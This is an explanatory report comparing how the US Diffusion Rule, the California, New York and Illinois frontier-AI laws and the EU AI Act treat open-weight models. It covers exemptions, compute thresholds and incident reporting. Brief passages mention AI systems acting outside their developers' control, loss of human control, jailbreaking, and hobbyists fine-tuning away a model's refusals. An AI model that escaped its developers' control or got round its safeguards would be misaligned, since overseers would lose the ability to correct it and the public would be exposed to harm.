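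The law firm Perkins Coie explains the exceptions in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them securely and outside countries under a US arms embargo. BIS would normally refuse licences for everyone else. The rule also covered closed models trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls.

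AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies, contains strict guidelines for storing model weights. Data centres had to keep the weights on dedicated devices, have no windows in the core server areas, and have either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. But the same guidelines end with an exemption for "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", so a company required to guard a model this closely could still post it on the internet.

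US export rules generally do not cover published information, and BIS exempted published model weights on the same principle. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) cautions that some open-weight models might not qualify as published, depending on their licence terms. BIS cited the NTIA report in support of the exemption. But NTIA had recommended monitoring alongside its advice against restrictions, and most of that monitoring did not exist.

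### How an open release could free closed models

BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that this applied even to closed models above 10²⁶ FLOP. WilmerHale says that BIS measured power by training compute. In effect, the threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP or the compute used to train the best open-weight model, whichever was higher.

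Suppose the best open-weight model took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. This is below 10²⁶, so the ordinary threshold applies and the three closed models in the table all need licences. Another company then publishes a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Closed model | Training compute | Before the new open release | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Licence needed | No licence needed |
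| B | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| C | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The owners of A and B can now export the weights freely, although they have neither changed their models nor published them.

*The Parting Blow*, from ArentFox Schiff, bases the comparison on the compute needed to train the most advanced published model, while Perkins Coie bases it on the minimum compute needed to match that model's performance. If the new open-weight model had used its 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP inefficiently and performed no better than A, counting the compute it used would still lift the controls on B, even though B was better than any model the public could download. Under Perkins Coie's version, B would remain controlled.

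Neither version works well if the open-weight developer is unusually efficient. If the new model matched C using only 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would stay at 10²⁶. All three closed models would still need licences, even though anyone could download a model as good as the best of them.

Companies could also build closed models from open-weight ones without a licence if the additional training stayed within a limit. Perkins Coie puts that limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or 25% of the total, whichever is higher, while WilmerHale puts it at 10²⁵ FLOP or 10%. Developers could determine for themselves whether a model was exempt or ask BIS to decide.

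The controls on weights never took effect in practice. According to Perkins Coie, the threshold was about double the compute of the most advanced models at the time, and BIS believed that no existing model met it. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) reports that BIS also promised a replacement.

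### Controlling only what is secret

Exempting published weights made sense. BIS can stop a company from sending a secret file abroad, but requiring a licence to export a copy of a file already on a public website protects nobody. There is also little point in controlling a closed model when a stronger one is freely available, since this burdens the owner without depriving an adversary of anything.

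But this reasoning applies only to weights that are already public. Before publication, the government can regulate an open-weight developer as easily as a closed one. BIS judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. That may have been right in January 2025, when the largest models were well below the threshold. But the exemption had no upper limit, so it would have covered a published model more dangerous than any closed model the rule controlled.

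Suppose a company has trained a closed model above the threshold, and the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company would need a licence to send the weights to a single Indian company, and BIS would normally refuse one. But it could publish the weights for everyone in the world, including that Indian company, without a licence. Publishing the model would also free its competitors' less powerful models from control.

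Most companies would probably not have published a model just to escape the rule. A company that sells access to its best model would lose much of the model's value by giving it away. The incentive would be stronger for a company that makes its money in other ways, or one that wants to undercut rivals that are ahead of it. The rule gave such companies a reason to publish, which conflicted with one of its own aims. BIS wanted the most advanced weights to spread in stages, so that people could understand the risks of each generation and develop safeguards before the weights were available everywhere, and publication would skip those stages.

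BIS could have avoided this by imposing some duties whether or not the developer planned to publish the model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes a similar argument about the White House's 2026 review of frontier models, which reportedly leaves out open-weight models. The article argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights. Under the Diffusion Rule, such a duty could have required developers to test every model above the threshold before exporting or publishing it. Copies that were already public would have stayed exempt, but developers could no longer have avoided the rules by publishing a new model.

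### The 2025 AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which supported open models more strongly than NTIA had. It left developers to decide whether to release their models openly, and argued that American open models could become a worldwide standard in business and research, which would give the country a strategic advantage. It called for better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It also asked NTIA, which had proposed the monitoring system a year earlier, to help smaller businesses adopt open models.

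The plan gave CAISI the job of testing frontier models for threats to national security, but it did not specify which test results should lead a developer to keep its weights private or the government to intervene.

OpenAI released gpt-oss less than two weeks after the plan came out, though it had said months earlier that it intended to. Amazon has since published Ergo, but in December 2026 the leading open-weight model was still Chinese.

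## California, New York and Illinois: from shutdown duties to published safety plans

In February 2024, while NTIA was still studying open weights, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. In August, the Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

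Open-weight developers objected to SB 1047 because it required them to be able to shut a model down, held them responsible for versions that others had modified, and imposed a duty of care covering both. Amendments changed all three provisions before the final vote.

### The duty to shut a model down

The bill as introduced defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on computers in the custody of "a person", without requiring that person to be the developer. On a strict reading, nobody who had published a model's weights could have complied.

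The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), limits a shutdown to the training of a model and to copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer". The developer would have needed the ability to carry out a shutdown before it began training, and would have had to describe when it would use it. After publishing the weights, it would still have needed to be able to switch off its own service, but would have had no duty to stop copies held by others.

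The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off whatever a customer was training or running if that customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. This might have stopped a large company retraining a published model, but not someone running a copy on a few rented chips.

So the shutdown duty in the final bill was compatible with open release. Nobel and colleagues' view that no open-weight frontier developer could have complied fits the early drafts better. Other duties in the final text were still awkward for such a developer. For example, the developer had to take reasonable care that people could trace harm done by a modified version of its model to that version, which is difficult when anyone can alter a copy in private.

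### Who is responsible for a modified version

The final bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. An earlier version, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, also covered models that used less compute but could be expected to perform as well. Dropping that clause made the bill easier to apply but left unusually efficient models uncovered.

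The bill originally treated every modified copy of a model as a derivative of the original, however much work someone else had put into it. Under the amendments, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that involved. The European Union also uses compute to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties, but measures it as a share of the compute used to train the original.

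Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for $200 million and publishes the weights. Three other companies then fine-tune it, paying the same price for computing power.

| Who fine-tunes the model | Compute | Cost | Responsible developer under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist removing its refusals | 10²¹ FLOP | $1,000 | Probably the original company |
| A software firm | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $20 million | The original company |
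| A rival AI company | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $40 million | The rival |

The software firm spends twice the cost limit, but its version stays the original company's responsibility because it used too little compute.

The hobbyist's case is uncertain because of what looks like a drafting error. The bill's list of derivatives includes copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes cheap fine-tuning, which is how people usually remove a model's refusals. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend this, since the bill elsewhere requires developers to test for the removal of safeguards. There is a similar gap above the compute threshold. If prices had fallen enough that the rival's 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP cost only $8 million, its version would have been neither a new covered model nor a derivative.

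The original company would have kept some duties even in relation to the rival. Its safety plan would have had to explain how its tests accounted for the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model. It also couldn't have used its licence to pass its liability on to the people who downloaded the weights, because the bill made such terms void.

### Reasonable care and the ban on dangerous releases

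The April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) allowed a developer to make a "positive safety determination" by concluding that it could reasonably rule out certain dangerous abilities, even if someone later modified the model. A developer that could not conclude this had to take all the bill's precautions. Later drafts required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe enough, and in August the legislature weakened this to reasonable care.

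Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, requires a company to do what a sensible company would do in the circumstances. It does not make the company liable for every bad outcome. In judging a developer's care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

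The bill also barred developers from making a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative, would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Such harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

This ban was a bigger obstacle to open release than the shutdown duty. A closed developer could point to its filters and account bans to argue that a risky model was safe to offer. An open-weight developer would have needed evidence of how the model behaved after someone had removed its safeguards. Tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss a year later could have satisfied a court, at least if the model proved weak enough.

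If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For the $200 million model in the example, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an order against the developer. Such an order might have blocked a planned release, but it could not have reversed a release that had already happened.

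### Objections and the veto

Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, opposed the bill. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024), Meta vice president Rob Sherman wrote that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". He also complained that it relied on nonexistent standards and would lead to different rules in different places.

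The bill imposed no duties on anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model, so it posed little direct risk to start-ups. But they worried that companies like Meta would stop publishing models for them to use. A company that publishes weights cannot foresee everything strangers will do with them, so its lawyers might advise against publishing even if the risk of losing a case were small.

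Wiener responded mainly by amending the bill, and pointed out that the shutdown duty no longer applied to copies outside the developer's possession. Supporters could also say that the duty of care was hardly new. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis cites California's Civil Code, which already makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. That answer is fair but incomplete, because a negligence case normally begins after someone has been hurt, while SB 1047 required the developer to judge the risk before release and let the state act on a threat.

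Meta's complaint about standards was harder to answer. The bill required developers to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute, which in 2024 had published little to help developers decide whether a model was safe to release. California's guidance was not due until January 2027. Until then, an open-weight developer would have had to guess how much testing a court would consider reasonable.

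Newsom vetoed the bill because of which models it covered, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reports; his reasons had little to do with open weights. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored the setting in which a model was used. His veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, called for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then appointed a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025.

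### SB 53 and the laws that followed it

SB 53 was meant to put the working group's advice into law. It requires developers to publish how they manage the most serious risks, and they face penalties if they mislead the public or break their own rules. In a later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the same committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". It has no shutdown duty, no duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing a dangerous model.

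New York almost went further with its RAISE Act. The version its legislature first passed in June 2025 would have banned a developer from releasing a model that it had determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts that version's penalties at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A 2026 amendment replaced the text with one close to SB 53. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no ban on release and much lower penalties.

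Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as built on the same template. Illinois' main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. The other two states have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

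| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Full duties apply to | All developers of covered models | Developers with revenue over $500 million | The same | The same |
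| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |

All three laws distinguish between a frontier developer, which has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a large frontier developer, which also had revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous year. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they will do if it could. The framework must also cover how they use outside testers, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents.

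Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new model, stating, for example, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but the main civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that spent heavily on training and gave its model away might therefore have duties under these laws but face no fine for neglecting them.

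A developer could avoid the duties by training efficiently enough to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53's findings, printed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The threshold could miss open-weight models in particular, because they may need less compute than the closed models they catch up with.

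### Publishing weights as deployment

All three laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing the weights meets this definition, so an open-weight developer must have its transparency report ready by the day of release, just like a company that launches a closed service.

Giving the model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Illinois adds research to this exception. A developer can therefore send the weights to outside testers before deciding whether to publish them, without triggering the duties that come with a release.

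Few duties continue after a developer publishes a model's weights, and an open-weight developer can meet all of them. A large developer must keep following its safety framework and review it every year. The laws do not require it to monitor, patch or recall published copies. The rule on securing weights applies only to unreleased weights, so publishing them does not breach it.

The framework can, however, create duties that the law does not. If a developer writes that it will look for dangerous modified versions of its published models and warn the authorities, it must do so or risk a penalty. That risk makes the promise more credible than a voluntary one, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave it out.

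New York and Illinois prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's identity, owners, addresses and contacts. The developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. The developer must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

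The Illinois audit could reveal more. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. If a framework promises tests on a version of the model with its refusals removed, the auditor can check that the developer ran them. But a yearly audit might come months after the developer releases the weights, and the auditor cannot rule that the framework itself is too weak.

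That version also requires the developer to keep each audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. A closed model stops being deployed when its developer retires it. The text does not specify when deployment ends for an open-weight model, whose copies may stay in use indefinitely.

### Reporting an incident with a modified copy

Suppose the hobbyist in the earlier example gives the modified model to someone who uses its expert help to release a biological weapon, killing 60 people. This exceeds the laws' threshold for a catastrophe, which is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

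The hobbyist has no duty to report it under any of the laws. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used enough compute to meet the threshold, and the hobbyist used a tiny fraction of that amount. The rival company that spent $40 million on fine-tuning would not qualify either, although SB 1047 would have made it responsible for its version. The Illinois law is less explicit about whose compute counts.

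The company that published the original model must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". None of the laws specifies whether a copy modified by someone else still counts as one of "its" models. The better reading is that it can, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from deploying a model, and deployment includes making it available for modification. A company could argue otherwise, and no court appears to have settled the question. SB 1047 was clearer but narrower, since it required reports only about derivatives that the developer controlled.

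Even on the broader reading, the reporting deadline depends on what the company knows. In California, the company has 15 days from discovering the incident, while in New York and Illinois it has 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. It has no duty to search for incidents. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the state might first learn of an attack from a victim or a security researcher.

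New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for the harm. An open-weight developer could use this argument if someone had deliberately removed its model's safeguards. But the argument concerns blame for the harm and doesn't excuse a failure to report.

Much plausible misuse falls outside the reporting duty. A cyberattack counts towards a catastrophe only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directs a modified model step by step to shut down hospitals, the attack does not meet that part of the definition, however much damage it does. SB 1047 would have covered attacks on critical infrastructure in which a model gave precise instructions to a human. The laws also require reports when unauthorised changes to a model's weights lead to death or injury, but a developer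 that publishes weights has usually authorised people to change them.

These gaps matter because officials were counting on incident reports to show which risks were growing. For open-weight models, the reports will probably miss most of the harm that happens on other people's computers. A state that wants to know about that harm will have to gather evidence elsewhere, for instance from hosting companies, victims and its own tests.

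### The decision to release

The three laws reconcile openness with oversight in a limited sense. They impose the same duties on open and closed developers, and open-weight developers can fulfill all of them. This is possible largely because the laws leave unresolved whether any model is too dangerous to publish.

SB 53 does not clearly forbid a large developer from changing its framework to allow a release that the framework had ruled out. For example, a framework might rule out publishing any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A developer that had trained such a model could change the framework on 1 March to allow the release, then publish the weights on 2 March with an accurate summary of the risk. It would have until 31 March to publish the new framework and a justification for the change. If it had kept the old framework and ignored it, it would be in breach,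 but the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training the model.

Another problem is that a developer may publish its transparency report at the same time as the weights. If a worrying report on a closed model causes an outcry on launch day, the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, it is too late to do either. Requiring the report a few weeks earlier would give outsiders a chance to object, though the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

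The laws make one useful choice about marginal risk. When developers assess catastrophic risks, they may leave out information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss its model's advice on weapons just because an earlier open-weight model gives the same advice, which avoids part of the "boiling frog" problem. But the developer only has to assess and disclose the risk, and can still decide to accept it.

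Defenders of this approach see the laws as a way to collect evidence before deciding on stricter rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that acting too early could lock in bad policies and acting too late could leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a first step that lets companies design their own precautions while the government checks their claims. NTIA wanted something similar in 2024, but developers now have a legal duty to supply some of the evidence. The study's summary does not mention open weights. The unsettled questions it lists include which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. These questions all affect open-weight developers, but none of them concerns when a model should stay closed.

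### The return of the shutdown

By September 2026, Newsom had ordered state agencies to propose tougher rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. The order followed a series of incidents in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control. The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November.

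The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists proposals that would let the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. The list does not mention open weights.

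A shutdown order raises the same difficulty as the first draft of SB 1047, because a developer cannot shut down copies it does not control. The state could order a developer to switch off its own service, and perhaps order hosting companies in California to stop running the model or remove it from their sites. That would make a published model harder to use, but would not affect copies on private computers or in other countries. To avoid this difficulty, lawmakers could reuse SB 1047's final definition and limit the duty to copies that the developer controls, but the emergency power would then be weakest against published models.

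Minimum standards could do more, because they can apply before release. If California required every frontier model to pass a safety test before deployment, and kept SB 53's definition of deployment, the test would apply to open-weight models too. The state would then decide whether a developer could release a model, which it has avoided doing since the 2024 veto. The effect would depend largely on whether the test used the model as released or a version with its safeguards removed.

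The recommendations are not yet law. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January 2027, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on independent checks, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", as quoted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). In the same collection, AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, welcomes a proposal to classify companies that spend heavily on AI research as large frontier developers, whatever their revenue. This change would extend the full duties to well-funded companies that give their models away and earn little from them.

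## The EU AI Act: an open-source exemption that ends at systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, two months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Unlike the American state laws that followed, it gives open-source developers lighter duties, but only until their models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" as the Act defines it.

The duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers and ask them to take a model off the market.

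### Two tiers of duties

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn written descriptions into images or video. A model that can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count even if its training exceeded that threshold.

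The upper tier is for models with systemic risk. These have "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed the most advanced models, and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

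| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
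| Risk assessment, safeguards, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The documentation exemption in *Article 53* (European Commission online edition) covers models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. The article excludes models with systemic risk: "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks."

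The exemption rests on the idea that open release already provides much of the transparency that the required documents are meant to provide. But published weights reveal little about the training data, so the duties on copyright and data remain. Publication also doesn't make a dangerous model safer, which is a good reason for the exemption to end at systemic risk. The exemption is therefore fairly modest, sparing an open developer some record-keeping, much of which it might have done anyway to help people use the model.

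A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. Companies usually plan their computing needs in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model before its training is complete. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but not by pointing to safeguards it has added. This is sensible for open-weight models, since users may remove the safeguards.

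However, the developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve. A company that publishes a model in 2027 that would have led the field in 2025 could argue that it no longer belongs in the upper tier, even though it can do everything that worried officials in 2025. The Commission could reject the argument, but the definition has the same weakness as marginal risk, because a fixed danger looks smaller as other models advance.

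### Which licences count as open

To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. The European Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify it:

- permission for research or non-commercial use only
- a ban on passing the model on
- a separate licence for companies with more than a certain number of users
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

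The developer can still require credit, or require people who share modified versions to use similar terms. It can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly single out particular users. It can verify people's identities before they download the model, as long as it doesn't discriminate by, for example, country of origin. Identity checks would do little to keep the weights from dangerous people, because the licence must let every verified user share the weights with anyone.

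The exemption also depends on how the developer makes money. A developer can sell optional support or a premium version with extra features and keep the exemption. It loses the exemption if people have to buy support to use the model, or if the model is available only on the developer's own site and users have to pay or view advertisements. Collecting personal data in return for access counts as charging, unless the developer uses the data only for security.

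A company that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, publishes the weights under a free licence and sells a hosted version qualifies for the exemption. If it then requires firms with more than 100 million monthly users to buy a licence, it loses the exemption and has to write the documents it had been excused from writing, even though the weights are still public. If it had trained the model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have had the full duties under either licence, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model was an exception.

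The Commission's conditions are in some ways looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition, because a developer doesn't have to publish its training code and only has to summarize its training data.

### The one-third rule

The Act places its duties on a model's "provider", usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. Uploading a model to a public site normally counts as putting it on the market, even if the download is free. The site's operator does not become the provider by hosting the model. Someone who modifies the model extensively enough can become the provider of the new version.

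The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

Suppose a company trains a model with systemic risk using 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights. A third of that compute is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

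| Who modifies the model | Compute used | Provider if the original figure is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist removing its refusals | 10²¹ FLOP | No | No |
| A software firm | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | Yes |
| A rival AI company | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Yes |

The rival takes on the full duties for its version, including notifying the Commission. For an ordinary model, a new provider's duties would cover only the modification and the data used for it.

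If the original company keeps its compute figure secret, the software firm's limit drops from 2 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the firm becomes responsible for a model with systemic risk. The firm might avoid this by estimating the compute itself. The number of parameters in an open-weight model is public, but the firm would also need a good idea of how much data the original company trained it on.

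The hobbyist never becomes a provider under this test, although removing a model's refusals may change its risk more than the software firm's work does. The European Commission justifies the one-third limit partly by arguing that the original developer can't foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the hobbyist's.

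The rule can also leave a model above the systemic-risk compute threshold with nobody responsible for it at that level. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ exceeds the threshold. But neither company has to notify the Commission, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second added only 22% of the original compute, which is less than one-third. The Commission calls the one-third test indicative and could assess such a case individually if it learned of it.

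### What the Code of Practice asks before release

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way for developers to meet the upper-tier duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign have to show the Commission that their own methods are adequate, and can expect more requests for information.

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, which have all released open-weight models, but no Chinese developers. PPC Land reports that Meta announced it would not sign. The Act itself applies to all these companies if they offer their models in the EU.

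Signatories must assess at least four dangers: large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, humans losing control of a model, and biological, chemical and similar weapons. They normally define measurable levels of risk for each, decide which levels are acceptable and leave a safety margin. They may release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. This is stricter than the American state laws, which let a developer disclose a serious risk and release the model anyway. But the developer still sets the criteria, at least until the Commission objects.

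The code requires safeguards robust enough for the way the developer plans to release the model, including against "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking" (jailbreaking means tricking a model into ignoring its rules). This requirement also covers open weights, which have no separate chapter. A company that publishes the weights therefore needs safeguards that survive retraining, or has to show that the model is acceptably safe without any. A developer could also keep the weights private at first and widen access gradually.

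The code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and suggests fine-tuning as one method. An open-weight developer would therefore need something close to the worst-case tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. It must also bring in independent evaluators unless an early search finds no qualified ones, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

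### Comparing a model with one already judged safe

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have been through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the code came out in July 2025, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing harm, and its scores on up-to-date tests must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences.

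This avoids part of the "boiling frog" problem. A developer can't use a rival's model as a reference just because the public can already download it. The developer also needs all the information required for a full risk assessment of that model, which the weights alone don't provide. Most developers will therefore probably have to compare new models with their own earlier ones. The rule is weaker for older models, which can serve as references even if nobody assessed them as thoroughly as the code now requires.

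An open-weight developer also can't easily use a closed model as the reference. The closed model may be acceptable only because of filters and monitoring, which a published model would lack. So even if OpenAI's comparison showed that gpt-oss and o3 had the same scores, OpenAI would also have to show that publishing the weights did not materially increase the risk.

### Duties after the weights are public

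Before release, signatories must protect the weights from theft by criminals, including a team of about ten professionals with a budget of up to €1 million. This duty ends when the developer publishes the weights. It also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. The US Diffusion Rule had a similar exemption, but based on compute rather than capabilities. The code's exemption covers only security, so the developer still has to assess the model's other risks.

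Developers' other duties continue, including monitoring a model after release. Samwald and colleagues list ways to do this without seeing each user's requests. A developer can watch software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse, offer rewards for reporting flaws, or work with outside researchers. If it runs its own service, it must monitor the model there too. It must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe.

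Under the code, this monitoring lasts until the developer stops making the model available on the market. A developer might therefore argue that its duty ends when it deletes its download page, even if thousands of people still run copies. The Commission's guidelines support a longer duty, because they count a model's use as part of the lifecycle over which a developer must manage risk.

The rules on incidents are clearer than those in the American states. Signatories must check sources such as police reports, the news and social media for incidents, and make it easy for users and modifiers to report them. They must report serious incidents that their model led to "directly or indirectly", which seems to include the earlier example of a biological attack that used a hobbyist's modified copy. The original developer would have 10 days to report the deaths after learning that its model was involved.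 It would have two days if a criminal gang used the model to seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, whether or not humans directed every step.

The developer is more limited in what it can do with this information. It must update its risk assessment if new evidence undermines the case for release, and the code lists withdrawal and recall among the possible responses. For an open-weight model, these measures come too late to prevent most determined misuse, so the safety margin the developer chose before release has to allow for discoveries it will not be able to act on.

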